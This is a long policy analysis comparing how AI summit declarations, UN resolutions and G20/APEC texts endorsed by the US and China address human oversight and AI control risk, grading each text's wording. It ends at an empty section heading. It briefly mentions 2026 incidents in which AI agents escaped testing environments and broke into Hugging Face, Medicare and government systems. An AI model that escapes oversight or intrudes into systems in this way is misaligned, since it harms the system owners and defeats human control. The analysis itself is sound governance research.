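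Sam Altman of OpenAI, who spoke at the New Delhi summit, thought that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasts such forecasts with the summit's "notably mild" declaration, which took much of its language from past UN resolutions.

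Reports put the number of endorsers between 86 and 91, partly because countries kept joining and partly because some reporters left out the organisations. Daily Sabah reported that 86 countries and two international organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), had endorsed the declaration by 21 February, making 88 in all. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists 89 countries and the EU, which is the same total without the agricultural fund. An earlier copy of the list from the AI Impact Summit (2026), on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade, also has 89 names, but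 these include both organisations. Colombia has joined since, and the official list now has 92 names, of which 90 are countries. China and the United States are on both lists.

China endorsed the declaration but had a small presence at the New Delhi summit, which India, a strategic rival, hosted in the week of Chinese New Year. A vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, led a delegation and spoke at the plenary session, so Perrigo's description of China as "all but absent" is a little too strong. However, IAPS found the delegation smaller than the one in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements, and mentions reports before the summit that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. Chen presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative. He also told the plenary that AI brings risks and challenges as well as opportunities, according to I-AIIG (2026),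 an institute at Tsinghua University. That remark would have earned grade 1, one grade higher than the declaration.

Chen's rank does little to explain the wording, since a vice minister from the same ministry had represented China at Bletchley. The small delegation cannot explain it either, because the text was ready nine days before Chen spoke.

### Did the wording depend on who was missing?

The table uses the ministers' statement for Seoul and each summit's main declaration for the others.

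| Summit | Date | US in | China in | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Yes | No | 5 |
| Paris | February 2025 | No | Yes | 1 |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The pattern of lower grades when both the United States and China join a text does not hold. The grade rose by one when China dropped out after Bletchley and fell by one when the United States returned in New Delhi, both consistent with the pattern. But the largest change, a fall from 5 to 1, came between Seoul and Paris, and each of those texts was missing one of the two powers. Bletchley also fits poorly, because both governments joined a text with grade 4 wording.

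The comparison between Bletchley and Seoul still deserves some weight because little else changed. Britain was a host both times, the Biden administration was in office, and the lists of countries are nearly the same. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the first list only, and Mexico and New Zealand on the second only. Without China, the ministers at Seoul described the kind of AI behaviour that the Bletchley drafters had cut. China's absence may have made that possible, but the ministers also had six more months of research to draw on, including the interim version of an international scientific report on advanced AI, whose publication they noted. Alternatively, China may have stayed out because the text was strong.

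The host's agenda is the best-supported explanation for the decline after Seoul. Around the time of the Seoul summit, months before the US election of November 2024, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. France had therefore decided to give safety less room before the US government changed. India, the first host from the global South, organised its summit around seven themes. The trustworthiness of AI was one of them, and others included access to AI resources, skills and economic growth. Perrigo thought that the New Delhi summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a place for diplomacy.

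France and India had both agreed to the grade 5 passage in Seoul, so they evidently did not find such wording unacceptable, but they had other priorities for their own summits. A broad agenda also does not have to displace control wording. South Korea had added innovation and inclusivity to the programme, and the Seoul ministers covered both at length without weakening what they wrote about evading oversight. Such wording seems to stay in a text if somebody with influence over the draft wants it there.

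Wider membership is a weaker explanation than it seems, even though the number of countries grew from 28 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi, and more governments should mean more objections. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the Seoul passage, so poorer countries without frontier AI companies do not necessarily object to it. The order of events in New Delhi also counts against this explanation, because the draft of 10 February has the final wording on security but only placeholders for the endorsers' names. India may have kept the text mild to attract as many countries as possible, but it could have done so without most of them asking for anything.

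The four grades in the table fell from 4 and 5 under President Biden to 1 and 0 under President Trump. The hosts and the membership changed at the same point, between Seoul and Paris, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that the change of US government caused the drop. The American refusal in Paris cannot have been about control wording, because the statement had none. The US position was clearer in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios of the White House said on 20 February that "We totally reject global governance of AI", and India released a declaration with American backing the next day. If India wanted that backing, it had good reason to write "voluntary" ten times and to leave out anything that might call for international supervision. But India and many others could have wanted the same wording for their own reasons.

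The promises AI companies made at two of the summits provide further evidence. In Seoul, they promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a frontier model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Several companies never published the safety frameworks they had pledged there. In New Delhi, IAPS reports, companies promised to share anonymised insights into how people use AI and to strengthen evaluations in more languages. These promises were much weaker than those made in Seoul, although neither set required agreement from Washington or Beijing. This suggests that the hosts and the companies themselves had lost interest in the subject.

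The need for the United States and China to agree therefore explains at most the difference between Bletchley and Seoul. In Paris, the host's agenda probably mattered most. In New Delhi, the host's agenda and American policy pushed in the same direction, and the drafts made public so far don't show how much each contributed.

A bilateral acknowledgment could therefore draw on only one summit text with control wording that both governments joined, the Bletchley Declaration. The strongest sentence on control in the series is in the Seoul text, which only the United States joined of the two, under an administration that has since left office. The New Delhi Declaration contains no control wording to reuse, but it does not retract the earlier wording.

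### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists seizing the opportunities of AI for prosperity and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as its two priorities. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to run the CERN laboratory, in charge of the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the summit and host the next one in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*.

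The programme uses the word "safe" again, but "safe use" is about what people do with AI and need not cover what an AI system does against their wishes. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the summit will focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not govern AI alone. Parmelin's aims will be difficult to reconcile with Kratsios's position, and a text built around global rules could easily lose the American endorsement that India secured.

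However, Switzerland will be the first host in the series to draft a summit text after the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins of 2026. The Indian hosts in New Delhi could still treat AI agents that evade their overseers as a research topic.

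## The United Nations General Assembly resolutions on AI

Any of the UN General Assembly's 193 members can object to a draft, whereas Britain, France and India could each choose the guests and set the agenda for their AI summits. The United States brought a resolution on AI to the Assembly four months after the Bletchley summit, and China followed with its own that summer. By August 2025 the Assembly had adopted four main texts on civilian AI, all without a vote, and both governments had joined every one. None of the four names control risk, though three include human oversight as a safeguard.

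| Text | Adopted | Who led the talks | Human oversight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | United States | Yes, with automated decisions about people as the example | 3 |
| Resolution 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | China | No | 2 |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | Facilitators | Yes, "robust" | 3 |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | Facilitators (Spain and Costa Rica) | Yes, "robust", as a topic for discussion | 3 |

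### How the Assembly makes a resolution

One state, the lead sponsor, usually writes a draft and invites other delegations to discuss it in closed meetings called informals. China held four rounds of consultations on its 2024 resolution, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). When a draft belongs to the Assembly as a whole, two facilitators run the talks instead. Spain and Costa Rica spent many months doing this for resolution 79/325, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

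Under a silence procedure, negotiators circulate a draft with a deadline, and it counts as agreed unless a delegation objects in time. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), a version of the Global Digital Compact dated 11 July 2024, is labelled "Draft Under Silence Procedure" in its cover line. The General Assembly adopted the Compact more than two months later.

The lead sponsor submits the finished draft, and the UN publishes it with the names of the first co-sponsors. Other states can add their names until the Assembly acts. The draft then goes either to one of six main committees first or straight to the full Assembly, as all three numbered resolutions in the table did.

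Journalists often describe adoption without a vote as unanimous, which overstates the support. China's resolution had over 140 co-sponsors, and the other members didn't object. Xinhua wrote of "over 140 countries saying yes", although no country voted.

Explanations of position can be very broad. According to a United Nations transcript, Argentina disassociated itself from every paragraph that did not match its foreign policy and promised to send a list later. A reader who saw only the record of adoption would think Argentina supported all of those paragraphs.

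### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States wrote UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), to direct AI toward the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, which cover matters such as poverty, health and education. Much of the resolution is about helping poorer countries obtain the technology and the skills to use it.

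The Assembly describes safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and responsible, and as systems that respect human rights and international law, protect privacy and are oriented to sustainable development. The resolution contains no test for any of these qualities. Reliability is the closest of them to control, but an agent can be reliable at its task and still break into a government portal to complete it. A definition meant to cover control would include whether people can correct or stop the system.

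One of the 17 measures that the Assembly encourages governments to take concerns AI systems "that make or support decisions impacting end-users". Governments should promote transparency, predictability and human oversight of these systems, "such as, for example, through review of automated decisions". The other examples are a human alternative to the automated decision and redress for people whom the decision harms. These examples evidently address cases such as a computer refusing someone a loan or a visa. Review works in such cases because the applicant knows there is a decision to complain about. It would do little about an agent that hides its actions from its own developers. The words "for example" leave room for other kinds of oversight, so a government could argue for a wider reading, but the text offers little support for one.

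According to the Assembly, the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems poses risks, for instance when people release them "without adequate safeguards". This wording plainly covers misuse, but "improper design" also covers faults that developers introduce without meaning harm, and the possible consequences listed include a higher risk of accidents. The Medicare break-in of 2026 could fit this description if OpenAI released its agent without adequate safeguards.

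That sentence still falls short of describing control risk, because it covers only harm from things people did badly or with bad intent. If a company followed every accepted practice and still produced a system that pursued an aim nobody gave it, that system would not be covered. Tucker and colleagues, who blame corporate oversight for the Hugging Face break-ins, could endorse the sentence. The governments at Bletchley had written about "unintended issues of control", which can arise even when nobody has been careless.

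A few practical measures in the resolution would help with control risk, although the text does not mention it. The Assembly encourages testing for vulnerabilities and risks before deployment, and investment in safeguards across a system's life. It also encourages ways for users and third parties to report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents". Washington and Beijing had therefore both backed the idea of reporting incidents before they announced their incident channel in September 2026. But that channel is between governments, while the resolution describes reports from the public about products in use.

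In one passage, the Assembly also calls on states to stop or avoid using AI systems that cannot be run without breaking international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. This is firmer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, which sets no point at which anyone must stop. However, the call applies only to threats to rights, regardless of whether people can still control the system.

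The resolution applies only to "the non-military domain". This limit avoids the usual confusion with weapons policy, because "human oversight" here cannot mean a commander's control over a weapon. But the same general-purpose model can serve both a ministry of health and an army, and the resolution covers only the first use.

The resolution gets grade 3 for its words on human oversight, but it does not name control risk. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, used stronger language when she introduced it. "Artificial intelligence poses existential, universal challenges," she said, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her example was deepfakes that undermine political debate, so she apparently used "existential" to mean very serious, not to refer to AI escaping human control.

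China was not among the 55 sponsors on the draft of 11 March. By the day of adoption, more than 120 other states had joined the United States, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, and China was one of the later ones. According to the White House's account of the presidents' meeting in Lima that November, each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. The United Nations summary of the meeting on 21 March gives the adopted text the same document number as the draft, so China appears to have sponsored the text after its wording was final. If Chinese diplomats won any changes, they did so in the closed meetings before 11 March.

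### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

China's resolution, 78/311, is narrower. In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), governments resolve to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, finance, infrastructure and joint research. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, introduced the resolution on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

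The Chinese resolution reuses much of the wording already agreed in the American resolution three months earlier. Both contain the awkward phrase "are such that they are human-centric", followed by much the same list of qualities, though the Chinese list omits protection of privacy, orientation to sustainable development, and responsibility. Both also name the same eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning".

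The July resolution also takes its sentence on risk from the American resolution of March, but softens it. The March text says that improper or malicious design and use "pose risks", and lists many harms. The July text says that the same conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges", where "could" and "potential" are redundant. It also omits the list of harms, which included accidents. Only the adjectives "improper" and "malicious" still distinguish design faults from misuse.

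Resolution 78/311 does not mention human oversight, and it omits the American passages on testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The Assembly mentions the "potential risks" of open models alongside their benefits, and elsewhere seeks to minimise the risks of AI in general. Like the March resolution, 78/311 excludes military AI, stating that it "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The text gets grade 2 because its highest-graded phrase is the one on malicious use. It does not name control risk either.

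China's resolution borrowed the sentences around the American clause on human oversight but left out the clause itself. This does not show that Beijing objected to human oversight. Wu Zhaohui and Premier Li Qiang had both spoken in favor of human control of AI by then, and China had co-sponsored the American resolution with the clause in it. China's own resolution dealt with training courses and computing infrastructure, which gave little occasion to raise the subject. Still, China did not feel it had to include human oversight.

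### What each government got from the other's text

The informal consultations were closed, so the best evidence of bargaining is the wording, which only supports guesses. Several phrases in the Chinese resolution look like American conditions. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", which protects companies from having to hand over technology. Equal opportunities in AI must go together with respect for intellectual property. The resolution also mentions human rights repeatedly. All of these were already in the March resolution in some form, so American negotiators could ask for them by pointing to a text China had backed.

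Other phrases look like Chinese demands that the Americans softened. The Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. It notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development and cooperation. A Chinese diplomat can read both as criticism of American restrictions on chip exports, while an American one can reply that the restrictions are lawful and that neither sentence names anyone. The passage on the UN's "central and coordinating role" also looks softened. China often argues that the UN should lead on AI governance, but the passage places this role in "international development cooperation", a much smaller claim that the Biden administration could accept.

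Concessions to China are harder to identify in the American text, because the passages that suit China would also have suited most developing countries. These passages call for wider access to technology and respect for each state's "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The United States needed support from across the 193-member General Assembly, so it had reason to include them regardless of China's position.

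China's motives for backing the March resolution are fairly easy to infer. The resolution called for nothing that China did not already favour and placed no limits on its military, so China gave up nothing by backing it. China could also use its language in a draft of its own. In July, China's representative argued that many developing countries were missing the economic benefits of AI while the digital divide widened, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The March resolution had begun with the same complaint, which helped China make that case.

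The United States benefited from co-sponsoring the Chinese resolution in July because this helped to entrench its own resolution, 78/265, as the starting point for UN work on AI. The Chinese resolution reaffirms 78/265 and lists it first among earlier resolutions, ahead of older ones. The United States may also have wanted to reciprocate China's co-sponsorship of 78/265 in March, and refusing to help poorer countries with AI would have been awkward to explain.

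None of these motives has much to do with control. The two co-sponsorships are good evidence that the governments could work on each other's drafts in 2024, and they show how quickly phrases can pass between them, but they give little evidence of what either government thought about the risk that AI might escape control. Both governments could have used the phrase from Bletchley, but it appears in neither resolution. In the preamble of the American text, the Assembly cites work by UN agencies and by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, but not the Bletchley Declaration.

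### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a political declaration on reforming international cooperation. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, has five objectives, one of which concerns AI governance.

Drafters added the language on human oversight to the Global Digital Compact midway through the process. In the first version, Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the principle on safe AI calls for reliable, explainable and inclusive systems but does not mention oversight. By 26 June, in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact rev2*, governments would promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight of AI systems", in keeping with international law. The adopted Compact keeps that commitment.

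For anyone worried about control, the Compact's wording is better than the American clause of March because it is not tied to automated decisions about individuals, so it can cover a research agent that nobody outside a laboratory deals with. "Robust" suggests oversight that holds up under strain, but the Compact does not explain what would make oversight robust or what it should protect against. Concern about discrimination or unaccountable officials would be reason enough to want such oversight, so the Compact also gets grade 3.

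States clashed over cross-border data flows and military uses of technology, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. It adds that some states remained dissatisfied with the final draft. The June draft had limited the AI work to the non-military domain. If delegations disagreed over military uses, that limit probably made it easier to agree on the rest, including human oversight.

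The Compact also committed the UN to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Both were already in the June draft, and a UN advisory body also recommended them in a report that September, CSIS notes. The panel and the dialogue have since mattered more than the sentence on oversight.

### Resolution 79/325 and the panel

Negotiations on the details continued into 2025, after the Trump administration had taken office, and led to resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It sets up a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Each year the panel summarises existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The annual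 Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days. One of its seven topics is "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", a phrase that comes almost word for word from the Compact.

The resolution gets grade 3 for that phrase, but the commitment is weaker than in the Compact. Governments agree here to discuss robust human oversight, whereas in the Compact they had undertaken to promote it.

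The earlier of two drafts from June 2025, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), already contained the oversight phrase, which hardly changed afterwards. The military exclusion grew. It began as a passing remark that the Compact concerns the non-military domain. In the next United Nations draft, the negotiators replaced this remark with the sentence from China's 2024 resolution that the text "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The final version also applies the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. At least one party evidently feared that experts with a mandate to study the risks of AI would write about weapons, but nobody seems to have been as worried about what they might write on control.

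The negotiators also added the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models to the topics in the earlier draft. China's resolution had mentioned all three together. China had defended open models at Bletchley and may have asked for this addition, though many developing countries want the same thing.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, includes no American statement on the resolution. That same morning, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only member to vote against it. It could have done the same with the AI resolution but chose not to. Although silence is the weakest form of assent,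 that choice is the best reason to count the resolution as a shared text.

China expressed its view through a statement for the "Group of 77 and China", a bloc of developing countries. Iraq's delegate, reading the statement, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and still wanted robust capacity-building and a real say for developing countries. In its own statement, the Group of 77 (2025) called the negotiations "complex and evolving". The UN's summary of the debate does not mention control risk.

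A few weeks later the United States did reject some of the language around these texts. In its *Explanation of vote* to the Assembly's disarmament committee, it disassociated itself from passages in 16 drafts because they referred to the Sustainable Development Goals, gender or the Pact for the Future, and said it "rejects all references" to the goals. The Compact is part of the Pact, and the American resolution of 2024 has sustainable development in its title, so the United States had turned against the framework of a resolution it wrote. It did not object to human oversight, and a negotiator could use the Compact's phrase "robust human oversight" without mentioning the development goals.

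### The vote on the panel's members

American acceptance of the panel lasted less than six months. On 12 February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

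The American representative expressed a "strong objection to the establishment" of the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This complaint was odd, since the panel may not prescribe anything. The United States had also let the Assembly create the panel in August. Her objection concerned who should deal with AI, and she did not dispute that AI carries risks or that people should oversee it.

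China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. So neither China's support for the panel nor American opposition to it was about control.

The experts' 2026 paper on loss of control goes further than any wording the Assembly has adopted. The resolution had asked only for research on "risks", a term broad enough to cover the subject. Neither government approved the paper, and the United States had voted against appointing the experts. A future negotiator could still quote the paper's definition of loss of control as scientific opinion from a body that the Assembly set up by consensus. This would be easier for China, which voted for the appointments, than for the United States.

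### The dialogue, and a Russian draft

According to the United Nations, the first Global Dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Under resolution 79/325, the outcome of each dialogue is a co-chairs' summary, which governments do not negotiate or adopt. The Geneva summary therefore has the same standing as the British chair's summaries at Bletchley and could not add to the wording that the United States and China have jointly accepted.

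In the Assembly's general debate that September, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that AI came up more often than climate change or human rights and that many leaders had framed it as a question of governance.

In late November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. This time American allies objected too. Ireland, speaking for the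 European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. The full Assembly makes the final decision on texts that a committee approves.

Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, connects the result with China's campaign for UN-centred rules, including the Xiong'an Vision, a document Beijing released in October. That campaign makes it likely that China voted for the draft, but does not confirm it. The campaign has a receptive audience. Mills cites a finding by the UN's advisory body that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives.

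The objections that EconoTimes reports were about which process should deal with AI and who should start it, and none concerned control risk. At Bletchley, somebody had the sentence on control weakened, but at the UN in 2026 the United States may vote against a text before its wording on control is discussed.

The next chance for new wording is in 2027, when the dialogue moves to New York. Its co-chairs must then hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings will feed into a review of the Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Delegations can reuse the phrase "robust human oversight" without much argument, but a sentence on AI acting against human intent would be new to the Assembly. American diplomats would have to negotiate it in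 a process their government has called an overreach, or stay away and decide afterwards whether to force a vote.

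## G20 and APEC leaders' declarations

The United States and China both belong to the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and to APEC, which consists of 21 economies around the Pacific. Unlike the UN General Assembly, neither forum takes votes, so a single member can keep a sentence out of a text. Most of the wording on AI that the two countries have accepted in these forums since 2019 is about growth, skills and investment. Some concerns human oversight or misuse, but none describes an AI system acting against human intent.

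### How the texts are made

The host government writes the first draft of the leaders' declaration and chairs the talks. Leaders' sherpas negotiate the text in the G20, and senior officials do so in APEC. Ministers responsible for finance, trade or technology meet during the year, and the leaders' negotiators can reuse phrases from the ministers' statements that everyone has already accepted. In the Shenzhen Outlook of November 2026, APEC (2026) describes its principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building".

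Under these rules, a delegation can easily refuse a line it dislikes, and the others must then decide whether keeping the line is worth a fight over the whole document. In a forum about trade and growth, a line on AI control rarely is. The final wording therefore tends to be whatever the most reluctant member will accept, so a missing phrase does not show that most members opposed it.

There is usually no public record of these objections, but there is one for the G20 finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. The United States issued the text as a chair's statement, and a footnote in G20 (2026) records that all members present agreed except China, "which objected to paragraphs 4, 10, 11, and 13". Those paragraphs cover wars and energy trade, global trade imbalances, and sovereign debt. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split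 with China on global trade* (2026) also attributes the split to trade imbalances and debt.

China objected to individual paragraphs but not to the passages on AI. In one, the ministers welcome investment in AI "while recognizing the importance of addressing risks" (grade 1). In another, they mention the "exploitation of AI by fraudsters" (grade 2). China's acceptance of these passages is slightly better evidence than ordinary silence, because its officials had clearly read the draft looking for things to strike out.

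The same statement describes AI risk more mildly than a warning the ministers received that week. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, told them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The ministers' statement mentions "potential financial sector" risks from AI and recommends using AI to strengthen cyber resilience.

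A chair's statement can also leave unclear who objected. South Africa used this form for the digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town in September 2025. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) opens with a commitment to the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United States was rejecting at the UN that autumn. The United States therefore probably did not agree to the text, but that does not show that anyone objected to the passages on technology.

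### The G20 from Osaka to Johannesburg

The G20 took its first wording on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of non-binding AI Principles drawn from an OECD recommendation. China is not an OECD member, so it accepted the wording through the G20.

Two of the principles bear on control. One, on human-centred values, is that those who develop and run AI should respect human rights and build in safeguards that leave room for people to decide. This provision is grade 3. The other, on robustness and safety, is that systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. An AI system that pursued an aim nobody gave it would presumably fail this test, but the principle does not distinguish that fault from any other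 dangerous one.

In 2024 the OECD revised its own principles, adding that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This comes close to grade 4, because the problem is the system's own behaviour, regardless of what its user wanted.

The OECD's 2024 addition does not appear in the G20's technology texts of 2026. In September of that year, the G20's innovation ministers acknowledged "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles", meaning the G20's own 2019 text, but wrote nothing about overriding a system or switching one off. An American negotiator could still propose the OECD's wording because Washington accepted it in 2024, but China has not accepted it.

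At New Delhi in September 2023, the G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and included appropriate human oversight in a long list of matters that governments must address for AI to be responsible. At Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, the leaders kept human oversight in a similar list. Both texts get grade 3. Neither explains what the oversight is for, and the items listed with it, such as privacy and bias, suggest harm to individuals from ordinary uses of AI. Brazil, the host in 2024, was more interested in development. The ministerial declaration from Maceió that September (G20, 2024), which was prepared ahead of the Rio summit, deals with AI under the heading "AI for inclusive sustainable development".

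Rio was the last G20 summit under the Biden administration. The Trump administration boycotted the next one, in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other members adopted a declaration without the United States. That declaration is therefore not a text joined by both the United States and China, regardless of its content on AI.

### Chapel Hill, September 2026

The United States then took over the G20 presidency and reduced the agenda. According to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), Washington had stripped it of substance and saw the leaders' summit in Miami mainly as a setting for a meeting between Trump and Xi. Technology stayed on the agenda, and innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, with guests including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

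The delegations had different aims. A White House official said beforehand that the United States would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI, Stan reports, while Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Jiang Chenghua, a Chinese vice minister of commerce, called for a fair global system of AI governance with broad support and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

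The result was much closer to the American position. In their joint statement, the G20 ministers (2026) call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. They do not mention the UN or any new body. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying "we had all 20 countries agree". He added that people sometimes like to stay out of a consensus "to make a point". China had done something similar over trade and debt in Asheville the day before, but it accepted an AI text with none of the UN mechanisms it wanted.

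The ministers repeatedly ask for "secure and trustworthy" AI, whereas the resolution the United States took to the General Assembly in 2024 used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The word "safety" occurs once in the Chapel Hill statement, in a clause about comparing test data between trading partners. The statement gets grade 1 because the ministers mention risk only in general terms, as something from which good policy protects people. They do list "transparent institutional accountability" among the conditions for using AI in public services, but this concerns how government departments run their projects and hardly counts as human oversight.

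They also affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs", and expect competition to help make models secure and trustworthy. Competition could work for reliability, since customers soon notice wrong answers. It works less well for control risk, where the harm may fall on someone who never chose the model. For example, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and the Australian government, and neither was the customer using the agent.

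The ministers adopted a second text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which never mentions AI by name. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told reporters the principles could apply to "any novel development and within any legal system". Most of the principles concern funding research and bringing products to market. This text also gets grade 1 because it refers to managing risk.

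Two of the Carolina Principles matter more for control risk than their drafters probably intended. In one, governments aim to limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Kratsios gave the example of drone deliveries, which aviation law was not written to cover. Control risk could also qualify, since hacking laws are generally written for cases where a person meant to break in. In the other, governments support faster approval of pilot projects because "supervised environments carry lower risk". That reasoning is sensible for drones but may not hold for AI agents, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face that summer had escaped from testing environments.

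### Gyeongju, November 2025

The Gyeongju Declaration, which APEC leaders adopted in South Korea on 1 November 2025, uses the word AI in eight of its 25 paragraphs, on subjects from customs procedures to health care (APEC, 2025). The leaders also endorsed a separate text, the APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which sets out plans for innovation, training and investment in infrastructure (APEC, 2025).

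Neither text names a risk from AI; the closest is a reference to "challenges in the rapidly evolving digital landscape". The leaders want AI to be secure, accessible, trustworthy and reliable, but they recommend "human-centered approaches" only for policies on the workforce, education and training. They encourage "responsible use of AI" as a matter of public awareness, but make no one answerable for what a system does. Both texts get grade 0.

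The Initiative shows clear signs of bargaining. The leaders acknowledge their "different approaches" to AI policy, and the reviews they encourage are voluntary. They also acknowledge South Korea's decision to set up a regional AI centre, and specify that South Korea alone will fund and run it. At least one member apparently wanted written confirmation that it would not have to pay for the centre or be responsible for it.

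In July 2026, APEC ministers meeting in Chengdu, China, adopted a statement on promoting digital and AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The next day, a high-level forum organised by APEC (2026) issued a Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region, which listed "the secure development and deployment of AI" as its first priority.

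### The Shenzhen Outlook

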